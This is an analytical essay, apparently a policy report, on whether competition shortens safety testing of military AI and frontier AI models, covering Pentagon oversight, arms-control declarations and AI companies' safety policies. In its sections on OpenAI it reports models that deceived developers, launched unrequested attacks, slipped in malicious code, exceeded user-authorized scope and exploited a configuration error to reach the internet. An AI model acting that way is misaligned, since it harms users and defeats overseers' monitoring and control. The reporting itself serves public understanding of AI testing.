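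Congress also tried to protect the office's budget. Section 904 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the director "to fulfill the duties and responsibilities" set by law. It also calls for resources for contracts with federally funded research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows the department is breaking these requirements. The department can reply that the right amount is a matter of judgement and that most of the damage GAO described came before the act. A later budget request that left the staff shortages in place would be stronger evidence for the lawmakers' view.

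The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets separate rules for autonomous weapons. Developers must show through realistic tests that such a weapon works as intended against an enemy trying to defeat it. Senior officials must also approve the most autonomous kinds before development and again before fielding. Defensive systems such as Patriot are largely exempt from the senior review but not from testing. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials, so the amount of testing required depends heavily on who is checking.

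In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The update was still pending on 24 July (Noah Tan, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026), and the 2023 version appears to be the latest one published.

Revising the autonomous weapons policy could weaken or strengthen testing. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The short deadline also troubled him, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But the same presidential memorandum requires agencies to test AI systems for security and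 reliability, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the directive should cover more systems. It says software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon, even when a person or a separate missile does the firing. Under that definition, the rules for autonomous weapons could cover much of a targeting platform like Maven. If the department adopted the definition and kept its present testing rules, it would require more testing while trying to field AI faster.

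NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". An operator can take responsibility for a known weakness, but nobody had taught the Patriot crews how their system was likely to fail.

In 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Hegseth can change a directive more easily than a law, so a department in a hurry would find rules enacted by Congress harder to waive. Someone would still have to check that the services followed them.

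### China and Britain

China strengthened its written testing rules shortly before the United States cut back its oversight. Regulations signed by Xi Jinping took effect in February 2022 and divide testing into three stages. Testers first check whether equipment meets its technical specifications, then whether it works in combat conditions, and finally how it performs once units have it. Official Chinese accounts emphasized realistic combat conditions, which suggests that leaders thought earlier tests had been too easy.

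Chinese defence experts have also written openly about their country's problems with military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts worried about shortages of useful military data, about testing and evaluation, and about whether commanders could trust the results. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its developers have little recent combat data of their own to train or test with.

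These articles are evidence that Chinese specialists take testing seriously, but they don't show that China's armed forces do it well. In 2023 the military body that manages equipment development asked the public for tips about corruption in purchasing since 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run that body for most of the period, lost his post as defence minister a few months later, and the Communist Party expelled him in 2024 for taking bribes. Corrupt officials might pass faulty equipment even if the rules are good, and China has no public equivalent of GAO to report it.

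So an American official who cuts testing on the assumption that China is doing the same has little evidence for it. Chinese developers may be skipping trials under pressure from their leaders, or they may be delayed by the problems their experts describe. A Chinese official can learn far more about the American side, and could reasonably conclude from Hegseth's speeches that the United States has decided to take more risk.

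Britain built up independent oversight of military safety after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 blamed, among other things, years of budget cuts and reorganization that had distracted the Ministry of Defence from safety. The ministry then set up a regulator for military aviation, and later a wider Defence Safety Authority.

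That did not prevent noise and vibration in the Ajax armoured vehicle from injuring soldiers during trials. An internal review in 2021 found that people had raised concerns years earlier, but that the ministry had given safety less weight than cost and schedule. Some in the Army expected soldiers to put up with the vibration. Like the Osprey, Ajax came under schedule pressure even though no rival was about to field something similar.

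The ministry's 2024 policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, requires testing throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for the risks. Britain's 2025 defence review then called for much faster purchasing because of the threat from Russia, including contracts for some commercial technology within three months. These targets apply to signing contracts and leave the testing policy in place. An armed force facing a dangerous rival can evidently speed up purchasing without first closing its testing office, though Britain has yet to show that its testers can keep up.

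## What has happened to testing at AI companies

Competition has more clearly changed AI companies' safety promises than their testing. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time from months to days, but in September 2026 it shelved a new model that had done badly in safety tests. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development, citing its competitors as a reason. Outsiders know little about how either company made these decisions. They know more about some older products because investigators could demand the records after people died.

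### Uber and Boeing

Horowitz and Scharre's commercial examples were self-driving cars and airliner automation. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to stop the car from braking at false alarms.

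A few months earlier, Uber had also reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. The NTSB concluded that the operator had been looking at her phone, and named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed, but did not blame competition or the schedule.

The evidence of schedule pressure comes from journalists. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber wanted to start a driverless service by the end of the year, and that its Arizona team was preparing to impress a new chief executive. Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported almost 5,600 miles in California, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. Uber therefore looks like the gambling laggard described in the draft by Stafford and colleagues. But a trial with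 a dummy crossing mid-block would have been cheap, so hurry alone does not explain why nobody had discovered the fault.

Investigators found much stronger evidence of schedule pressure at Boeing. In 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported that competition with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the 737 MAX's schedule and avoid slowing the production line. An automated system on the aircraft, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both 737 MAX crashes that sensor gave false readings.

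Boeing assumed pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off at the same time, so they had not shown how confusing the failure would be.

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to want its tests to show that simulator training was unnecessary, as well as to finish them quickly.

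### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The story relied on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the shorter testing reckless. City AM and other outlets attributed the change to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

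OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

In 2024 The Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

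Outside evaluators also had little time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance. It might therefore have underestimated what a determined user could do with o3.

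### Better measures than days

If testing time falls from months to days, the company could be testing less or testing faster. An expert who needs six minutes to grade each answer on a 10,000-question safety test would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Another AI model might grade all the answers in an afternoon. If its grades are as good as the expert's, finishing sooner doesn't make the test any worse.

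Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety policy, it said it had supported a laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish.

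Frequent testing can also crowd out thorough testing. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months. It had found that the shorter interval made teams concentrate on running evaluations often rather than on developing more comprehensive tests and better methods.

The access outside evaluators get is a more useful measure of testing than the number of days it lasts. Besides sending the model questions, they may need to see its reasoning, try it without its safeguards, or train it further to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. They also need to be free to publish what they find.

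It also matters whether anyone tested the final model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions, which the company said were basically identical to the released ones. That may be true, but even a little further training can change a model's behaviour. The long testing of GPT-4 had this weakness too. OpenAI's "GPT-4 System Card" says that the outside group checking whether the model could act autonomously had no access to the final version and could not train the model further.

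The timing of results also matters, because customers and governments can still act on them if they are published at release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, and xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. People may have been using a model for a month before a late report comes out.

Less is known about how long companies tested the models they released in 2026. OpenAI says that outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. But the UK's AI Security Institute published some of its most worrying findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, at least 17 days after OpenAI launched the model. In simulations, the model carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, more often than earlier OpenAI models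 did. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into shared projects.

The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) uses the findings to argue that governments should decide which models are safe to release. The publication date does not show when the institute ran its tests or whether OpenAI had seen the results before the launch.

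### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections that each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

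The commitment always had an exception for competitors. In the original policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, a footnote widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that if it used the exception, it would press the American government to regulate. Many people still took the pause to be binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

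Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, so the world might end up less safe.

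Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It changed its policy because of what it expected its rivals to do. Such expectations cause races to the bottom, although Anthropic kept all its existing protections and lowered only its promises about future ones.

The company also gave two reasons without mentioning rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also doubted that one company could provide the protections needed at higher levels. The research organization RAND had concluded that securing a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". But a company with no competitors could have dealt with both problems by waiting, so they became reasons to drop the pause only because waiting would have put the company at a disadvantage.

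Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has promised to keep its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by states, are mostly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those its rivals already impose, it must describe that comparison. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

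An appendix covers competitors directly. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic made these commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
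| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first row resembles the two-team race model, in which a wider gap lets the leader take more care. The second is a form of conditional cooperation that lapses if a single competitor is careless. The table does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

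Two of the three commitments apply only to models that Anthropic itself judges to be "highly capable". Its models qualify only if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that merely keeping the pace steady would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. The same threshold determines when Anthropic must have outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report.

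Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, since it would have cost the company so much. They came to like the new policy more, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty to a promise they expected Anthropic to break. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

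The old rule was easier for outsiders to check, and greater openness does not replace that advantage. Outsiders could in principle have checked whether Anthropic had paused when its protections were not ready. To check the new commitments, they would also need to know how close Anthropic thinks its rivals are and how safe it thinks they are.

### Clauses about rivals in other frameworks

OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times story. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. Under the conditions OpenAI attached, it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe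 harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework of the same month included no explicit exception, but its definition of risk had a similar effect because it depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might not meet that definition.

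OpenAI's version is easiest for outsiders to check because the company has to announce any adjustment. Under DeepMind's wording, a company could quietly do less and cite the rest of the industry as the reason. OpenAI's policy and the 2024 version of Anthropic's both start from strict requirements that the company may loosen if a rival is careless. Anthropic now starts from more modest promises and adds to them if its rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the older approach keeps the strict requirements in place until the company finds evidence that justifies loosening them.

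All of these exceptions have some logic. If criminals can already get help from one unprotected model, a second company does less good by refusing to help them. But small increases can add up. Suppose one careless company's model helps 100 criminals a year, and each further company that drops its safeguards helps 10 more who could not or would not use the other models. Each further company can truthfully say that it adds only a tenth as much harm as the first, but if six companies reason this way, they help 60 more criminals a year.

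A company can write an exception into its safety policy without using it. OpenAI still requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and in September 2026 it placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, in its highest category for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could have argued that competitors were close behind, but it applied the stricter requirements.

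### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

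*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope that users had authorized, and the other concerned how it reported its own actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made the model more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is useful to a customer who wants a long job finished, but it may also make a model more likely to work around a restriction. This tradeoff between safety and performance was in the model itself, so more testing could reveal it but not remove it.

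This is the best evidence that competition does not always defeat testing. OpenAI had close rivals and a nearly finished product, and the announcement came a day before its annual developer event. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to Jackson. The company still held the model back because of its own test results. How many days the tests took is not public, but it hardly matters, because they found the faults and the company acted on them.

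OpenAI had already slowed down that summer. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

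It also reported that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company with a fixed computing budget would have to do about 17% less of that work to make room for the monitoring. This is one of the few published figures on the resources a frontier developer needs for safety, though it covers monitoring alone and varies a good deal between tasks.

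EconoTimes reports that OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. In a statement on 18 November, OpenAI said that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed. By then it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so that launch came at most about seven weeks after the planned one.

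OpenAI's bar was not especially high in some respects. The company was still selling GPT-6 Astra on the day the UK's AI Security Institute published its findings about unrequested attacks. It may have been more willing to withhold a model that was worse than its predecessor than to withdraw one that customers already used. OpenAI also planned to build future versions on the same underlying model after trying to correct the faults, and outsiders have to rely largely on the company's word that it has corrected them.

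### How much competition explains

OpenAI had several reasons to be careful in September that had little to do with rivals. Its agents had broken into another company's systems. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also mentions employee resignations and public warnings from former researchers. The American government had shown that it was willing to intervene. In June it had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and get approval for each customer's access, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back.

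OpenAI may also have lost less than usual by delaying, because it already could not serve all its customers. Demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, Siddiqui reports. Still, OpenAI evidently felt competitive pressure even as it paused. It describes its pauses as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, and the company was asking for outside limits.

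OpenAI's decision not to launch in October fits models of a long race better than models of a sprint for a single prize. OpenAI lost some customers and suffered some embarrassment, but it could release another model in November. If its leaders had believed that whoever launched first in October would win permanently, they might have made a different decision based on the same test results.

Anthropic's change is stronger evidence of competitive pressure, because the company named its competitors as the reason. That explanation may be self-serving, since blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise was too burdensome. But the two explanations are hard to separate, since the promise was burdensome largely because keeping it could have meant falling behind. The change concerned future protections, so it does not show that Anthropic tested any existing model less.

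The evidence suggests but does not prove that OpenAI shortened its tests because of competition. Several people with direct knowledge thought the tests had become less thorough, and the company had launch dates to meet, but automation could account for much of the time saved. News coverage is also selective. Staff who are unhappy about rushed tests talk to reporters, and companies announce the models they hold back, but neither has much reason to mention an ordinary release for which testers had enough time.

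Written test plans would make it easier to find out why AI companies drop tests. Someone had listed all of the Osprey program's tests beforehand, and without that list investigators could not have counted the ones it skipped. If AI companies kept similar lists, an auditor could see which tests they dropped and whether they dropped more in the weeks after a rival's release.

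## Public commitments and common standards for testing

A government can publicly promise to test its AI weapons properly, and it can agree with other governments on what proper testing involves. Both steps work by changing what states expect of each other, since a state has less reason to skip trials if it believes its rivals are running theirs. Neither step prevents a state from fielding an untested system.

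### How a promise could change a test

A state that publicly promises to test its AI systems fully might reassure a rival. Without that promise, the rival's analysts could mistake an absence of trials for a sign of technical progress. If they believe the state is testing fully, they have less reason to fear a sudden deployment.

A public commitment can also help a government's own testers, even if other states don't believe it. If a program manager wants to drop the jamming trials for a new radar classifier, a tester can object by citing a declaration that the minister signed, and the manager then has to argue against the minister's policy too. Horowitz and Scharre expected officials to use such documents in this way. But a declaration alone gives testers little protection at the Pentagon, where Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

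Over time, promises may build a norm. If enough armed forces commit to testing, officers may come to see fielding untested AI systems as unprofessional, and a government that fielded such systems would have to explain itself to its allies.

### When a rival should believe it

A government that has cut its trials gains at least as much as a careful one from convincing its rival that it tests. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears. It should pay more attention to costly signals, meaning statements or acts that would be expensive for someone insincere. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted these signals by how the sender pays for them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applied the scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023):

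- Tying hands: a leader makes a public commitment, for example to test AI models, and pays in reputation only if the government breaks it.
- Sunk costs: a state pays at the start and cannot get the money back, as when it builds a test range.
- Installment costs: a state commits itself to paying over time, for instance for continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: a state pays at the start but may recover the cost later. A model that engineers can interpret takes extra effort to build, but may be easier to fix.

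Take again the air-defence commander who will run eight more months of trials only if she puts the chance of the enemy fielding a similar system below 37.5%. She thinks the enemy will field one if it is skipping trials and will not if it is testing fully, and that the two are equally likely. The table shows how three signals would change her estimate if careful and hasty states sent them at these rates:

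| Signal from the enemy | Careful states that send it | Hasty states that send it | Her new estimate that the enemy is hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech in favour of testing | 100% | 90% | 47% |
| A newly funded test range | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| An announced delay for more tests | 30% | 2% | 6% |

The speech hardly changes her view, because nearly every hasty state would give it too, so she still fields her system early. She runs the trials if she sees either of the other signals.

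Expensive signals also have problems. A careful state that cannot afford a range will look hastier for not having one. In this example, seeing no new range raises the commander's estimate of the chance that the enemy is hasty from 50% to 69%. A hasty state could also build a range and use it only to try out prototypes, and a later government could stop using a range that already exists. Testers' salaries are more informative, because a government has to keep paying them and outsiders may notice when it stops. Foreign analysts could read about the Pentagon's 2025 cuts to DOT&E in the press, and had no reason to think the cuts were a bluff.

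A delayed deployment is harder to fake, since the state goes without the weapon for months. But the enemy may not be able to tell a delay for testing from ordinary engineering trouble. If the government explains the delay, it reveals that its present system has faults.

The strength of a government's promise to test its AI systems depends on how likely the government is to be caught breaking it. Suppose a government gains 10 units of benefit by skipping trials and loses 30 if it is exposed. It will keep its promise only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. Outsiders rarely see military tests, so the chance may be closer to 5%, and the loss from exposure would then have to be more than 200.

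Promises also have to hold when circumstances or governments change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a different promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but two of the risks it discusses also apply to promises about testing. First, the temptation to break a promise can grow after a state makes it. If war looks close and skipping trials becomes worth 40, a penalty of 30 is too small to deter the state even if exposure is certain. Second, a state's intentions can change when new people take office, so a sincere promise from one administration may be poor evidence of what the next will do.

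Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Voters have more reason to object to a broken promise to test weapons, because an untested weapon endangers their own soldiers as well as foreigners. Members of Congress have objected to cuts in American testing for that reason.

### What states have promised

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them in early 2020. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Testing is covered mainly by the "reliable" principle, which commits the department to testing each system for its defined uses and throughout its life. Horowitz and Scharre treated the adoption of these principles as an early case of a state promoting norms for military AI, but noted that the principles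 were also meant for audiences at home.

The United States promoted similar language internationally through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it unveiled in February 2023. Under the November 2023 version, states should ensure that "the safety, security, and effectiveness of military AI capabilities" undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance". The testing should cover each system's "well-defined uses" and continue throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating, states should also check that "critical safety features have not been degraded".

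Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "appropriate" and "rigorous" mean more testing where a failure would do more harm. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. Other parts of the declaration support testing indirectly, for example by asking states to define a system's uses and train its operators. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no failure rate or number of trials. Each state's own defence staff do the auditing. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but they decide for themselves what is appropriate.

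By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. The total reached 47 later that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) puts it at 60. China has not joined.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, on the initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research institute, records how the two largest military powers dropped out of its agreements:

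| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 signed the declaration at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish foreign ministry's later list, in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine.

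REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña text, is more specific about testing than the Political Declaration. In it, states agree to write testing requirements into their policies, doctrine and purchasing. Where appropriate, they are also to certify systems against requirements that match the risks, and to link each system to the uses for which testers have validated it. A buyer who followed this would have to ask for new evidence before using an office chatbot to help choose targets. The text also warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them. The United States and China, whose rivalry most worries people, have not accepted these terms.

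The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on AI in the military domain in 2024 and 2025, both sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. These have mainly produced discussion, including a Secretary-General's report with states' views and a call for a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. A third resolution, in 2025, dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged the United States and China to talk to each other.

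### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have been talking about AI, but mostly about who makes decisions and what to do after an incident. Their officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

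The new dialogue opened in September 2026, alongside trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced that they would continue it to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)) and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

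After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI. He said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

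None of these announcements mentions testing, and human involvement is no substitute for it. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had a human crew. A government could fully keep the Shenzhen promise and still field a system that nobody had tested in snow or against jamming. It might even test less because it expects a person to catch the mistakes.

### What a testing standard would specify

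Two states can promise "rigorous" testing and mean very different things. A common standard would reduce this ambiguity by defining what counts as a failure, how rare failures must be, and how confident testers must be that failures are that rare. A standard for radar classifiers would need separate limits on how often they label an airliner a threat and how often they label a missile harmless, because engineers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

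A common standard would also have to specify the operating conditions. Suppose a classifier fails once in 10,000 tracks in clear weather and once in 50 in snow, and the standard allows one failure in 1,000 overall. If only 1% of the test tracks come from snowstorms, the measured failure rate will average about 0.3 in 1,000, and the system has a 41% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A unit that spends a tenth of its time in snow would see about 2.1 failures in 1,000, twice the limit. If a tenth of the trials had been in snow, the chance of no failures would have been only 0.2%. A useful standard would therefore set a limit for each important condition, or require testers to match the mix of conditions that crews will face. It would also require tests with jamming, deception and ordinary crews.

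The hardest part of a testing standard to write is the rule for updates. Restarting testing after every change to a model would give developers a reason to leave known faults unfixed, but never restarting it would let them pass the test with one model and deploy another. A workable rule might require a fixed set of automated tests after every update, and a full new trial when the results change by more than an agreed amount or the system is put to a new use.

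Military standards could build on civilian engineering standards, as Horowitz and Scharre suggested. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, sets a maximum failure rate for each safety level. At the strictest level, equipment in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years for a single unit. Engineers therefore also inspect the design and the development process, but this works poorly for a machine-learning model whose logic nobody can read. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, may be a better starting point. It covers accidents in which nothing has broken but the system misjudges what it senses, and it has developers search for dangerous situations they had not thought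 of.

NATO members already share standard tests for ammunition, which expose it to hazards such as burning fuel and bullets and grade how violently it reacts. The alliance adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and in 2023 one of its boards began work on a certification standard. Such a standard would help allies check each other's systems. For example, a British pilot who flies through an American air-defence zone needs to know that the system below will recognise the aircraft, and a shared test would let Britain ask for the evidence in a form its own testers understand.

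Checking whether a rival follows a standard is much harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at one how many trials its software passed. A state could share a test report that leaves out the failed runs. Letting inspectors rerun the test would show an enemy where the system fails, and the state could still load different software after they left. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expected common standards to be most useful among like-minded states. Allies and customers can refuse to buy or connect an uncertified system, but China and the United States can't put that pressure on each other.

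### Objections

A state that praises testing and then neglects it may do more damage than one that says nothing. Horowitz and Scharre warned that such statements can seem insincere and weaken the norm, especially if other states fail to point out the contradiction. The United States now runs this risk. It wrote the Political Declaration, then issued a memorandum in January 2026 that named testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that while U.S. officials were opening talks with China in September, Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI. A Chinese official who read both the Declaration and the memorandum would reasonably give more weight to the memorandum, since it came with orders and deadlines.

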